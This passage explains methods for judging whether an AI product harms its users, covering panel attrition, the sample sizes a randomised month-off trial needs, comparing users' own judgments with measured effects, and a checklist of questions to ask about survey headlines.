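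Keeping people in a panel is difficult. The survey by Spanakis and colleagues was the third phase of a long-running study, and 44% of those invited responded. Researchers can give more weight to respondents from groups that tend to drop out, but this helps only if those who stay resemble those who leave in the ways that matter. Researchers also need death records to account for participants who die. A panel also takes years, and an AI product may change completely in that time.

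A randomised break, like the month without Facebook, is the only one of these remedies that measures what the technology itself does, but it is expensive because it needs a large sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation, a trial needs about 1,570 people who take the break and as many who don't. Testing light and heavy users separately doubles the total to nearly 6,300. Even then, the heaviest users may refuse to take part.

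A trial also measures an average effect, so it does not directly give the share of users who are harmed, but it can show whether people are right about that average. Researchers could sort users by their logs, ask each of them the two-step question about loneliness, and then assign half of each group to a month without chatbots. The question could ask about that month, so that it and the trial measure the same thing. If light users guessed the effect correctly and heavy users underestimated it, that would be good evidence that heavy users are worse at judging how the habit affects them.

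### Questions to ask about a headline

Someone who reads that "most users say it does them no harm" could ask:

- Did the survey ask for an overall verdict, or about particular things such as sleep, money and friends?
- Were users comparing their lives with the past, with other people's lives, or with how they would be without the product?
- Has anyone checked how many harmed users say no, and how many unharmed users say yes?
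- Do the results show heavy users separately, and did logs or the users' own estimates identify them?
- Did the survey include people who had quit?
- Could users lose anything, such as a job or their self-respect, by admitting harm?
- Has an experiment measured the effect on similar users, and how long did it last?
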